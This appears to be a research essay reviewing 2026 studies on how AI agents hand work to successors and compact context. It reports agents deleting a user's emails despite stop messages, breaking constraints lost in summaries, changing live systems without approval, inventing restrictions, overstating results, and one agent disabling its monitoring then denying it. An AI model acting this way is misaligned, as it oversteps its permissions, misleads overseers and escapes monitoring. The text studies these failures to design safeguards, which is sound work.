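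Continuing could also cost more than starting again. When Opus continued from Haiku's full trajectory, a task cost $1.61 on average, compared with $0.72 for Opus alone. Letting Haiku finish, discarding its work and running Opus from the beginning would have cost $1.12 and solved more tasks. For GPT, switching from Luna to Sol was cheaper than using Sol from the start ($0.36 against $0.47), because Luna costs so little.

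Even the edits may have held the stronger model back. Opus solved 79.2% of the tasks from a clean start but only 72.4% when it inherited Haiku's edits. Sol solved 83.7% from a clean start and 79.7% with inherited edits. A successor that is much better than its predecessor should therefore at least consider redoing half-finished work, if nothing outside the files depends on it.

### Why a worse predecessor does harm

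One possible reason is that models rely too much on earlier reasoning that looks coherent. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that correct drafts in a model's context greatly improved its answers, while incorrect drafts made them persistently worse. Training that reduced the harm from incorrect drafts often reduced the benefit of correct ones too. Relying too much on earlier reasoning would explain both AWS results, because a strong model would repeat mistakes it would not have made itself and a weak model would follow a plan it could not have produced.

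A warning about the predecessor may not solve the problem. When the AWS researchers added a sentence telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, the share of tasks it solved rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%. This was still below its results with a summary by Haiku or with the edits alone.

Successors can inherit a wrong goal as well as wrong reasoning. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models manage a simulated hedge fund. Their instructions were to maximize profit, but they also received messages pressing them to choose companies with low emissions. When working alone, the newer models stuck to profit for all 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted towards low emissions.

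When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, several continued to drift even though the original instruction was still in their context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode usually identified the right goal but often failed to return to it completely. In a variant where the goal changed partway through, most successors invested new money correctly but kept the predecessor's wrong investments. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all stock-trading takeovers. More explicit instructions about existing investments helped some models, especially GPT-5-mini.

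These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more resistant. But the risk matters for safety work, where a goal can weaken gradually. If agents in earlier sessions on the monitoring team's project had begun to dismiss alarms after a quick look, a successor that read those transcripts might adopt the habit despite instructions to do a full review.

### When each successor is more capable than the last

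A project that lasts several years will probably use a series of increasingly capable models, so most of its major handoffs will be from a weaker model to a stronger one. The AWS results suggest that each new model should start from the files and a short record, with its predecessor's trajectories available in an archive. If it reads the old reasoning first, it may use its greater ability to improve a poor plan.

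However, "edits only" worked well in a test where the successor could recover almost everything it needed. The task description stated the problem, the code was in the repository, and Opus or Sol could run the tests again. But no model could recover the evaluation lead's ruling from the monitor's code. A team that drops the trajectory should still hand over the requirements, restrictions, measurements and completed actions that the successor cannot work out.

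Full trajectories did much better when they contained facts of this kind. In another test by the AWS researchers, the user revealed the requirements one at a time, and Opus recovered 86% of the quality gap after taking over from Haiku with the whole conversation. On hard questions that required web searches, Sol recovered 96% with Luna's full search history, though starting again with Sol would have been cheaper. These tests used only full histories, so they cannot show whether a good list of requirements or findings would have worked as well.

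The models in each pair were also available at the same time, and differed in price as well as ability. Nobody has tested whether a model from 2028 will be as easily misled by a trajectory from 2026. The later model may be better at spotting errors, but its predecessor's errors may be subtler than Haiku's.

### Structured state or the latest messages

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) used 1,039 tasks to compare two kinds of short text that a predecessor could pass to its successor. One was a word-for-word transcript of the last part of the conversation. The other was a *structured state*, which listed important facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work from the whole conversation. Both had the same number of tokens, so length could not explain any difference in results.

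In 300 of the tasks, the successor had to find the lines of code relevant to a fault. All six models did better with structured state. GPT-5.4's score, for instance, rose from 0.075 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrong lines. This is unsurprising, because in 217 of these tasks the predecessor had come across relevant files early and those files no longer appeared in the recent transcript.

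The other 739 tasks tested whether the successor could continue correctly. In one, the predecessor had already changed the address on a customer's order, and the successor had to report the order's state without changing the address again. Each task had between 8 and 17 criteria. Li and colleagues calculated the average share of criteria that a model met and the percentage of tasks in which it met all of them.

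Five of the six models had a higher average score with structured state. The exception, Kimi K2, fell from 82.8 to 79.5. It improved on tasks about earlier choices in a conversation but did much worse on tasks that involved tools. The share of tasks in which it met every criterion still rose from 27.5% to 36.5%, so its average fell because it did worse on the tasks it failed. Whether structured state helped Kimi depends on how useful a partly correct continuation is, and in safety work the one missed criterion might be the important one.

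The result also depends on the choice of criteria. For all six models, the share of tasks that met every criterion was 7 to 12 percentage points higher with structured state. When Li and colleagues added a criterion that checked whether the successor reported the order's status in a particular field, five of the six models did worse with structured state than with the recent transcript, though for four of those five the difference could be due to chance. The task selection also favoured structured state, because the researchers excluded tasks that a model could do too well with a short piece of recent transcript.

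GPT-5.4 was the only model tested with free-form summaries, and it did worst with them. It met all the criteria in 43% of tasks with a summary, 45% with the recent transcript, 52% with structured state and 58% with the full history. The length limit cut off the ends of some summaries, but structured state still scored higher on average when the researchers counted only complete summaries from comparable tasks.

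In another test, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the correct state directly, and it met all the criteria in 85% of tasks. So even with the full history, it often failed to work out what was still true. A team can save its successor this work by stating the current state explicitly, as long as the statement is correct.

A model can repeat a completed action even when the handoff records it correctly. In 19 of the address tasks, both kinds of handoff included a plain statement that the predecessor had made the change. With structured state, the six models still made the change again in 2 of 114 runs. These errors were rare and came from the same task, but a 2% chance of repeating a payment or deleting data twice would be serious.

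### Actions that nobody should repeat

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, tried to prevent such repeats with software. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and send the receipt, and the first model pays and then hands the task to a successor. A successor that starts again will pay twice, while one that sees the payment and declares the task done will never send the receipt. The successor therefore needs to know which choices and actions are final and which obligations remain.

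The method has three steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the software lists the user's confirmed choices, the actions for which it has a receipt, and the obligations still open. The successor cannot change this list.
2. The successor submits a complete plan for the remaining work. Where possible, it tries the plan on a copy of the system.
3. The software checks that the plan covers every open obligation and repeats no completed action. It then carries out the plan, and counts an obligation as met only when the real system confirms it.

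The order matters because a successor who wrote the list could leave the receipt out of both the list and the plan, and the two would still match. Checking each action as it happens would catch a second payment but not a receipt the successor never tried to send.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of tasks, such as customer service for shops and airlines, with GPT-5.5 taking over from the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. Only about 60% of the tasks reached a handoff, but the scores also include the tasks that didn't.

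| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 69.6% |
| Ordinary takeover | 58.9% |
| Takeover with the list | 62.1% |
| List and complete plan | 65.4% |
| List, complete plan and checks | 70.8% |

An ordinary takeover was barely better than the weaker model alone, which agrees with the AWS results. The list of open work added about 3 points, and most of the improvement came from the plan and the checks. This suggests that the list helps more if something compares the successor's plan with it. The complete method also cost 44% less than the ordinary takeover.

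In an audit, the list contained only 62 of the 68 changes the tasks still required. Later checks stopped four of the six omissions from doing harm, but in the other two cases the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. The method also works best when a system issues receipts. It could verify that someone had run the monitoring team's 200 harmful transcripts, but not that a successor had thought carefully about the results.

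### Finishing a task after compaction

Compaction, or shortening an agent's history, is also a kind of handoff. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could do it. The test used 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of the 12 models then cut the history to about 10% of its length. The original agent continued from the shortened version and could take no more steps than the successful run had needed from that point.

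On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It finished 68.5% with the best summaries, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, and 46.0% with the worst. Some of the drop from 100% probably comes from the strict step limit, because an agent could fail by taking a slightly longer route. The summaries also had to be severely shortened, to roughly 230 tokens in coding tasks stopped after a quarter of the work.

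The more revealing result is that the best time to compact differed between web searches and coding:

| Progress at compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

A coding agent saves its progress in the files, so late in the task a successor inherits most of the solution even if the summary is poor. A search agent's findings exist only in its history, so the later that history is compacted into a summary, the more findings can be lost. An early summary of coding work did not help, while later ones added about 14 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the later summaries contained things the code does not show, such as rejected alternatives and next steps.

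The researchers also examined the failed runs. When a summary omitted something critical, the agent repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often and could run out of steps. Summaries that presented a tentative finding as settled were more common in runs where the agent stopped too early or submitted a wrong answer (57%) than in runs where it ran out of steps (46%). A successor has a chance to notice an omission, but no reason to check a guess that the summary states as fact.

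A long project can reduce both risks by saving findings to files as it goes, with their sources and the degree of certainty.

### What to pass on, and to whom

Information about the earlier work helped KC and Budathoki's successors, while the AWS researchers got better results from strong models by withholding it. These findings seem to conflict partly because the experiments emphasize different outcomes. KC and Budathoki found clear savings in effort and smaller gains in solved tasks. Without Luna's trajectory, Sol also needed more effort (25 steps in total instead of 17), but it solved more tasks.

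The relative ability of the two models also matters. Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from Qwen's trace. Haiku and Luna also benefited from the trajectories of stronger models. The pattern is weaker in ordinary conversations. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the small model GPT-5-nano answered questions about a text slightly better when Gemini 3 had answered the earlier ones, while DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly worse when GPT-5-nano had answered them.

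How the earlier work was presented may also have contributed to the difference. KC and Budathoki labelled the trace as another agent's history and told the successor to check it, while the AWS experiment presented the full trajectory as the successor's own earlier work. The added warning had only a small effect, which suggests that presentation explains only part of the difference.

Taken together, the results support different handoffs for different situations:

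| Situation | What to pass on |
|---|---|
| The successor is about as capable as the predecessor. | Notes, or the full trace if it is short |
| The successor is much more capable and can recover the facts from the files. | The files, with the old reasoning in an archive |
| The successor is less capable. | The stronger model's reasoning, in full or as a summary |
| Important findings exist only in the history. | The findings, with sources and how certain they are |
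| Some actions must not happen twice. | A list of completed and open actions, with receipts |

A long safety project will often be in several of these situations at once. If a stronger model takes over the monitor, the team could give it decision records 14 and 15, the results so far and the list of open work, while archiving the sessions in which its predecessor tried to explain the false alarms.

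However, the monitoring team should record observations it cannot yet explain as well as its conclusions. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* studied chains of agents that had to work out unknown rules, some of which took more than one agent's lifetime to discover. An agent that did not yet understand an observation tended to leave it out of the note, so the next agent could not combine it with its own observations. For example, nobody has explained why the team's monitor gave the same transcript a score of 62 and later 58, but a successor who sees similar jumps elsewhere may be able to.

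### How far the results apply

Most of the evidence comes from short tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, Luna typically finished a coding task alone in 14 steps and Haiku in about 80. KC and Budathoki used small open models, and newer models have replaced several of the models used in the other experiments. Many of Li and colleagues' tasks were artificial, and the successor agents wrote progress reports about code but did not edit it.

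Nearly all the experiments also tested only one handoff, but errors can accumulate over many. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) cites a study in which the accuracy of delegated tasks fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. Its own experiments suggest that a structured format preserves information and makes errors easier to locate, but does not correct them. If someone wrongly records in the first note that the evaluation is complete, a structured format will pass that mistake on to every later successor.

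Studies of real projects are longer but less controlled. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) describes agent projects that people interrupted and resumed, one in eight rounds over 15 days. The agents continued successfully from checklists and logs, although one log still listed a round as running after it had stopped. The study had no comparison group without the logs. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) tested saved notes on fresh agents, using one person's software and research projects with a history of more than six million tokens. This history is closer in scale to a long project, but the study covers only three cases, all from the same person.

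None of these experiments followed a safety project for months. Their successors mostly had to finish an already defined task, and their success could be checked with a test or a set of criteria. The monitoring team's successor may have to decide whether the task still makes sense, and a wrong decision might not show up until the next leak.

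## How restrictions on action get lost between predecessor and successor

In most of these experiments, the successor was allowed to do anything that helped finish the task. The monitoring team's successor, by contrast, can edit the threshold but may not raise it without the evaluation lead's sign-off. A restriction like this can be lost from a record that is otherwise good enough for the successor to continue the work.

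### A deleted mailbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test mailbox, but her real mailbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting emails and continued despite several messages telling it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

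Sources differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports hundreds of deleted emails in an AI-written summary, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails. The explanation that the agent lost an instruction is Yue's own. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand and had not worked out whether she had missed something. The lost instruction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored the later messages.

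An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that Yue's explanation is at least plausible. The researchers gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletions. It then deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

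The rule survived in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user's first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. One summary that Wang and colleagues print may explain why. It had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, so an agent that read it and then the repeated rule would have contradictory instructions.

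### Why progress survives and prohibitions do not

The compaction experiments showed that a coding agent can recover much of its progress from its files. But a prohibition often exists only in the conversation, and obeying it leaves no trace in the files.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how compaction affects agents on three sets of long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding existing programs and training small language models. They varied how much text could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting, even though GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and twice at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from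 about 0.60 to 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest setting.

Compaction did not lower the two larger models' scores. But ProgramBench, the set in which agents rebuild a program, also forbids copying the original program and using the internet, and requires an original implementation. These three rules appear only in the first message, so after compaction they stay in the agent's context only if the summary repeats them. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary was based on the one before, so a rule missing from one could not reappear in the next.

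On average, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Newer models have replaced all three and may omit fewer, but a team cannot assume this from the newer models' scores on the task.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. From the conversations before a compaction, a language model extracted 269 instructions that still applied. The next summary omitted 19% of them, but the share depended on the kind of instruction:

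| Kind of instruction | Example | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| How to work | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Do not touch a certain file | 36.8% |

A second model that judged the same summaries found more omissions overall, 24.5%, but the same pattern.

Salle and colleagues suspect that prohibitions get lost because a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue, and it can continue without them, though incorrectly. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a related reason in *The Missing Boundary*. A progress report naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains, and it can seem complete even when it omits what the agent must not do and whose approval it needs.

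Asking the model to include the rules in its summary does not solve this. The prompt in the ProgramBench runs included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist. OpenAI's Codex uses a similar prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces. That prompt describes the summary as a handoff to another model and lists constraints among the things to include. Wang and colleagues tried a prompt aimed specifically at lasting instructions. It helped, but summaries of long chat conversations still kept fewer than 40% of those instructions.

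### When a missing rule leads to a violation

An agent that loses a rule does not necessarily break it. Salle and colleagues looked at 60 ProgramBench runs in which the agent had broken no rule before the first compaction. When a summary omitted a rule, the agent broke that rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the summary contained it. In the Claude Code sessions, agents violated 29% of the omitted instructions that became relevant again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Agents also cheat without having lost a rule. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with violations, the first violation came before any compaction.

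Violations were rare in ProgramBench partly because an agent that has no use for the internet will not break a rule against using it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested agents that did have a reason to break a rule. Each test began with a rule, such as never sending email outside the company. The agent then did some harmless tasks before receiving an ordinary request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models, with short summaries that left little room for anything but the task.

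No model broke a rule when it could see the full history. After the history was compacted once, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, and the two worst models did so in 59%. When the models were never given a rule, the rate was 47%. They never broke the rule when it was still in the compacted text, and broke it in 38% of runs when it was not. An attacker can also deliberately cause the rule to be lost, and these last two results include runs with such attacks. In a check limited to 81 runs, the rates were almost the same, at 0% and 40%.

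A long history could cause violations by itself, because models use information less well as the context window fills. Chen tested this with one model, GLM-5.1, which never broke the rule when given a long, uncompacted history. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary that omitted it, and in 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another continue from it:

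| Who wrote the summary | Violations when DeepSeek-V4 continued | When GLM-5.1 continued | When Claude Sonnet 4.6 continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Each figure is based on only 15 runs, but the rows differ more than the columns. GLM-5.1 seemed careful when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke the rule in about half the runs where it used another model's. A team that wants its restrictions to survive should therefore test the model that writes the handoff as well as the one that receives it.

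The Missing Boundary explains why the studies found such different rates of violation. Ying and colleagues varied two conditions independently: whether the rule was still in the agent's context, and whether the forbidden action was available as a tool. Five models each worked on six ordinary office and technical tasks, always with a permitted way to proceed. These are the shares of runs in which an agent did something forbidden, with 300 runs for each combination:

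| | Forbidden action unavailable | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in context | 0% | 9% |
| Rule missing | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the first column are by design, because an agent cannot take an action that does not exist. In the rest of the table, most violations required both a missing rule and an opportunity. Time pressure mattered less, raising the violation rate from 49% to 61% when both conditions held. The 9% rate shows that agents sometimes break a rule they can see.

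On ten further tasks under pressure, agents without the rule did something forbidden in 62% of runs. When Ying and colleagues restored the rule and changed nothing else, no agent did. On the four tasks with the highest rates, they then compared compacted histories with and without the rules. Agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the history omitted them and in none when it included them. Compaction is therefore safe in this respect if the rules survive it. The experimenters removed the rules themselves, so the 87% does not measure how often ordinary compaction would lead to a violation.

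One of the four tasks closely resembles the monitoring team's situation. After a failed software release, an agent had to prepare a plan for returning to the old version, but not carry it out. If a preliminary check failed, the agent was to report this and wait for the release owner. The check failed. The summary without the rule correctly stated that the aim was to recover the service, that the check had failed, and that a direct return to an older version was available. In all 25 runs with this kind of summary, the agent changed the live system without permission. It never did so when the summary included the rule, and in the run that Ying and colleagues describe, it asked the release owner.

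### Local rules and built-in norms

Chen's nine tasks included five rules that an organization might make for itself and four general safety norms. After compaction, violations of the organization's rules rose by an average of 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for the safety norms:

| Forbidden action | Increase in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| Send an email in a language other than English | 67 points |
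| Send an email outside the company | 62 points |
| Send a status report by email | 43 points |
| Spend more than $100 | 43 points |
| Change a database outside the approved region | 33 points |
| Delete data from a live database | 14 points |
| Read a secret access key | 10 points |
| Disclose a customer's social security number | 0 points |
| Switch off security logging | 0 points |

Developers train models to refuse actions like those in the last four rows, so a model may refuse them even after it loses the written rule. But it isn't trained to avoid sending status reports by email, so it needs the written rule for that. A test that checks only whether an agent still refuses obviously dangerous requests after compaction will therefore miss most of the damage.

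The evaluation lead's ruling is specific to its team. Raising an alarm threshold to reduce false alarms is ordinary maintenance, and on another team it might be what the successor should do. Many restrictions in safety work are similarly local, such as those against running a particular test on the live system, showing certain transcripts to the model under evaluation, or publishing before the review. A successor cannot be expected to guess them from general good sense.

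### Copying rules unchanged

The obvious remedy is to store the rules outside the summary and have the harness insert them word for word after every compaction, which Chen calls *constraint pinning*. None of the seven models broke a pinned rule in the main experiment. The rules took up about 47 tokens, a tiny part of a context window. Pinning also did not make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

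Someone still has to identify the rules. Wang and colleagues automated this with a small language model that reads only the user's messages and adds lasting instructions to a list, which the harness then attaches to each summary. In their tests, ordinary compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions, though this includes two crude methods that kept almost none. The separate list contained 90% to 95% of them. When an agent had to choose between two options, one of which followed the instruction, the list raised its share of correct choices from about 54%, barely better than guessing, to between 93% and 96%.

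Users can also help a little by stating a rule more firmly. With one model and prompt, prefacing the instruction with "This is an important constraint" raised its chance of being kept from 24% to 38%.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is only partly right to conclude from such results that rules disappear because a model rewrites the history, not because the history becomes shorter. A harness that keeps only the latest messages rewrites nothing, yet it loses every rule stated at the beginning. In Chen's comparison of four methods, this one led to the most violations (38%), while a method that also kept the oldest messages led to none. A harness has to keep the rule's original wording in the model's context, whether or not it rewrites the rest of the history.

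Some harnesses already protect rules in the system message, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was there, because the harness left that message intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was a user's instruction and by 45 points when it was an entry in the agent's memory. A rule that arises in the middle of a project will usually start in one of these two forms, so somebody has to move it to a protected place. After a context reset, only the files remain, and a rule that nobody wrote into a file will be lost.

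Copying has limits:

- The rule has to be explicit enough to quote. If the evaluation lead merely sounded doubtful about higher thresholds in a meeting, there is nothing to pin.
- A pinned rule can outlive its reason. Someone has to remove it when the evaluation lead signs off, or the next successor will wait for an approval that already exists.
- The model cannot tell from text alone who has the authority to change a rule. When a message falsely claimed that authority, violations rose from 0% to 17% despite pinning, and labelling the rule as impossible to override only reduced them to 10%. Chen concludes that genuine changes need a separate channel that text in the conversation cannot imitate.
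- The agent may read the rule and still break it, as in the 13 mailbox sessions where the user had just repeated it.

### A blocker that no longer blocks

Pinning suits a rule that someone states once, at the start. Many blockers turn up during the work, for instance when a reviewer notices that an approval is missing. The next agent learns of them from a plan or report that describes them in the writer's own words. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a document can mention a blocker but no longer present it as binding.

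In the main example, a company wants to send a summary to an outside supplier before a deadline. A reviewer correctly finds that the required security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that someone will complete afterwards and that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway. A check for missing information would not catch the problem, because the handoff does mention the approval.

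Sun and colleagues describe a complete blocker with four fields:

- The *stop status* says that a particular action is forbidden for now.
- The *prerequisite* is the unresolved condition, such as a missing approval.
- The *owner* is the person or body with the authority to resolve it.
- The *fallback* is what the successor may do in the meantime.

In 1,296 trials where a reviewer had correctly identified the blocker, the researchers had models write handoffs in ways that might weaken it, then gave each handoff to an agent that could not see the original policy. When the handoff passed on the blocker directly, no agent took the forbidden action. Agents took it most often, in 61% of trials, when the handoff left the approval to the successor without naming anyone responsible. Those handoffs weakened the blocker in 77% of trials. Passing the blocker through several summaries weakened it more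 often, in 97% of trials, but led to the forbidden action in only 32%. When handoffs fitted the blocker into an existing plan or repeated that the risk was low, agents took the forbidden action in about 30% of trials.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary handoffs, because the researchers asked for the weakened versions. They also told the receiving agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for warnings alone. A more suspicious agent would probably have stopped more often.

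The repairs are more informative. Sun and colleagues took 64 damaged handoffs, added all four fields or all but one, and ran each version twice:

| Added to the handoff | Agent recognized the blocker | Agent took the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four fields | 99.2% | 0% |
| All but the stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All but the prerequisite | 90.6% | 0% |
| All but the owner | 92.2% | 0% |
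| All but the fallback | 91.4% | 0% |

The stop status was the only field whose omission let any forbidden actions through. The omitted field sometimes survived in the original text, so the table may understate the importance of each one. In a separate test with newly written handoffs, the researchers added a single field at a time:

| Only field added | Agent took the forbidden action |
|---|---|
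| None | 81.2% |
| Prerequisite | 73.4% |
| Owner | 21.9% |
| Fallback | 10.9% |
| Stop status | 0% |

The prerequisite alone hardly helped, although it is probably what most people would write down. A reader told that "security approval is missing" still has to decide what follows from it. The fallback did well partly because the researchers also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the safe one.

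The test does not show that the stop status is enough, because it measured only whether the agent avoided one action at one moment. A successor who knows only that the action is forbidden cannot tell when the ban ends or whom to ask, and has no alternative to offer when someone presses for progress. Over months, people tend to ignore a ban that nobody can explain or lift. The other three fields are meant to prevent that, but nobody has tested this over a long project.

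Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs unchanged and told the agent to check for authorization before acting. This cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and stricter instructions cut them to zero. Such a check is a good safeguard, but the handoff remained just as misleading for anyone who received it later. Counting violations can therefore miss damage to the handoff. In one test, even a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers, although no agent took a forbidden action.

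### Invented restrictions and approvals

Handoffs can also contain rules that nobody made. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, gave small open models office and coding tasks with a list of what each task permitted, then compared the models' summaries with the list. In new test tasks, two models invented a restriction in 1.2% and 2.4% of their summaries, and recorded an approval that was never given or no longer in force in 0.1% and 1.3%. These are minimum figures, because the AI models that judged the summaries read only the ones a simple program had flagged.

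Invented restrictions often had an understandable origin. In one case, an agent asked to publish to a document under the wrong name, and the system refused. The summary then falsely said that publishing the release notes required explicit approval. The successor asked for permission in all four of its runs. Unnecessary requests waste time, and if they happen often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

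A false approval is more dangerous. In another case, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary incorrectly recorded that the manager had approved the renaming for when the maintenance window opened. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs, and in none when Chu replaced that sentence with neutral text. Over two sets of such cases, this replacement reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Almost all the false approvals came from one small model, so more capable models may produce far fewer.

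Vague rules seem to encourage agents to invent restrictions. Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agents' original instructions with one that limited the need for approval to cases where the rules or the user's request required it. In new test tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents asked for approvals they needed as often as before. The new wording is safe only where every requirement is written down. Elsewhere, it could stop an agent from asking a question it should ask.

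If the harness pins a sentence from an agent's own summary, it may permanently preserve something the agent made up. It should instead copy the words of the person who made the rule, as the list by Wang and colleagues does by reading only the user's messages. Records of approvals should likewise include who gave them, exactly what they cover, and whether anyone has withdrawn them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of agents' long-term memory that supports keeping such details. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the system kept a claim but dropped its source's limits on how an agent could use it. Labeling each entry with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

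### The evaluation lead's sign-off as a blocker

A hurried predecessor on the monitoring team might write: "False alarms are high and we will probably raise the threshold. Evaluation lead still has to sign off." Both sentences are accurate, but a successor could easily conclude that they should raise the threshold now and collect the signature later. With the four fields, and a line for the source, the entry could look like this:

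| Field | Entry in the handoff note |
|---|---|
| Stop status | BLOCKED. Do not raise the alarm threshold above 55. |
| Prerequisite | The evaluation lead's written sign-off for a specific new value. Not given as of 12 June. |
| Owner | The evaluation lead. Nobody else on the team can give the sign-off, and no agent can. |
| Fallback | Leave the threshold at 55 and run the 200 harmful transcripts. Prepare a separate treatment for the nightly job, but ask the evaluation lead before switching it on, because the ruling does not say whether it is covered. |
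| Source | Record 15, the evaluation lead's ruling of 14 April. Copy its wording and do not summarize it. |

The fallback matters here because the successor's task is to reduce false alarms, and the forbidden action is the quickest way to do it. The fallback gives them something useful to do first. The entry also notes a gap in the ruling rather than including a guess that the next successor might mistake for a rule.

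The team should also prevent violations directly, because a note, like the permits on Piper Alpha, can inform only those who read it. An automated check could reject any increase that the evaluation lead has not approved, and its error message could repeat the five lines above. A successor whose notes had lost the rule would then see it when trying to break it. However, the check would cover only the number in the file. A successor could get the same result by scaling down the monitor's scores, and only someone who knew the rule's purpose would recognize that as a violation.

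## Whether the record can be trusted

A blocker entry can have every field filled in and still be wrong. The monitoring team's entry lists the sign-off as missing "as of 12 June", but the evaluation lead may have given it by September. The predecessor may also have misread the ruling.

Four separate faults can make a record misleading, and a safeguard against one often does nothing about the others:

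| Fault | Example from the monitoring team | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The entry was false when written. | A predecessor reports that the harmful half of the evaluation has run, but the script crashed. | A link to output that someone else can reproduce |
| The entry has become false. | The note gives the sign-off as missing, but the evaluation lead gave it in July. | An expiry condition, and a look at the source before acting |
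| Someone altered the entry. | Before a review, someone changes 30 false alarms to 15. | A hash chain, with a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere |
| Nobody made the entry. | An agent raises the threshold for one night and logs nothing. | A second record that the agent does not write |

### Entries that were false when written

AI agents sometimes report better results than they got. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked recent models to invent a new technique for training AI models, and compared their results with those of a method from a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, so a successor who read only the write-ups would build on results the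 agents had not achieved.

An agent may also deny what it did. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that removed a monitoring component during a coding task and then told the user that it had not, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not count the incident among its most severe. One incident is little evidence of how often agents do this, but a false denial makes the removal harder for a successor to discover because it gives them a reason not to look.

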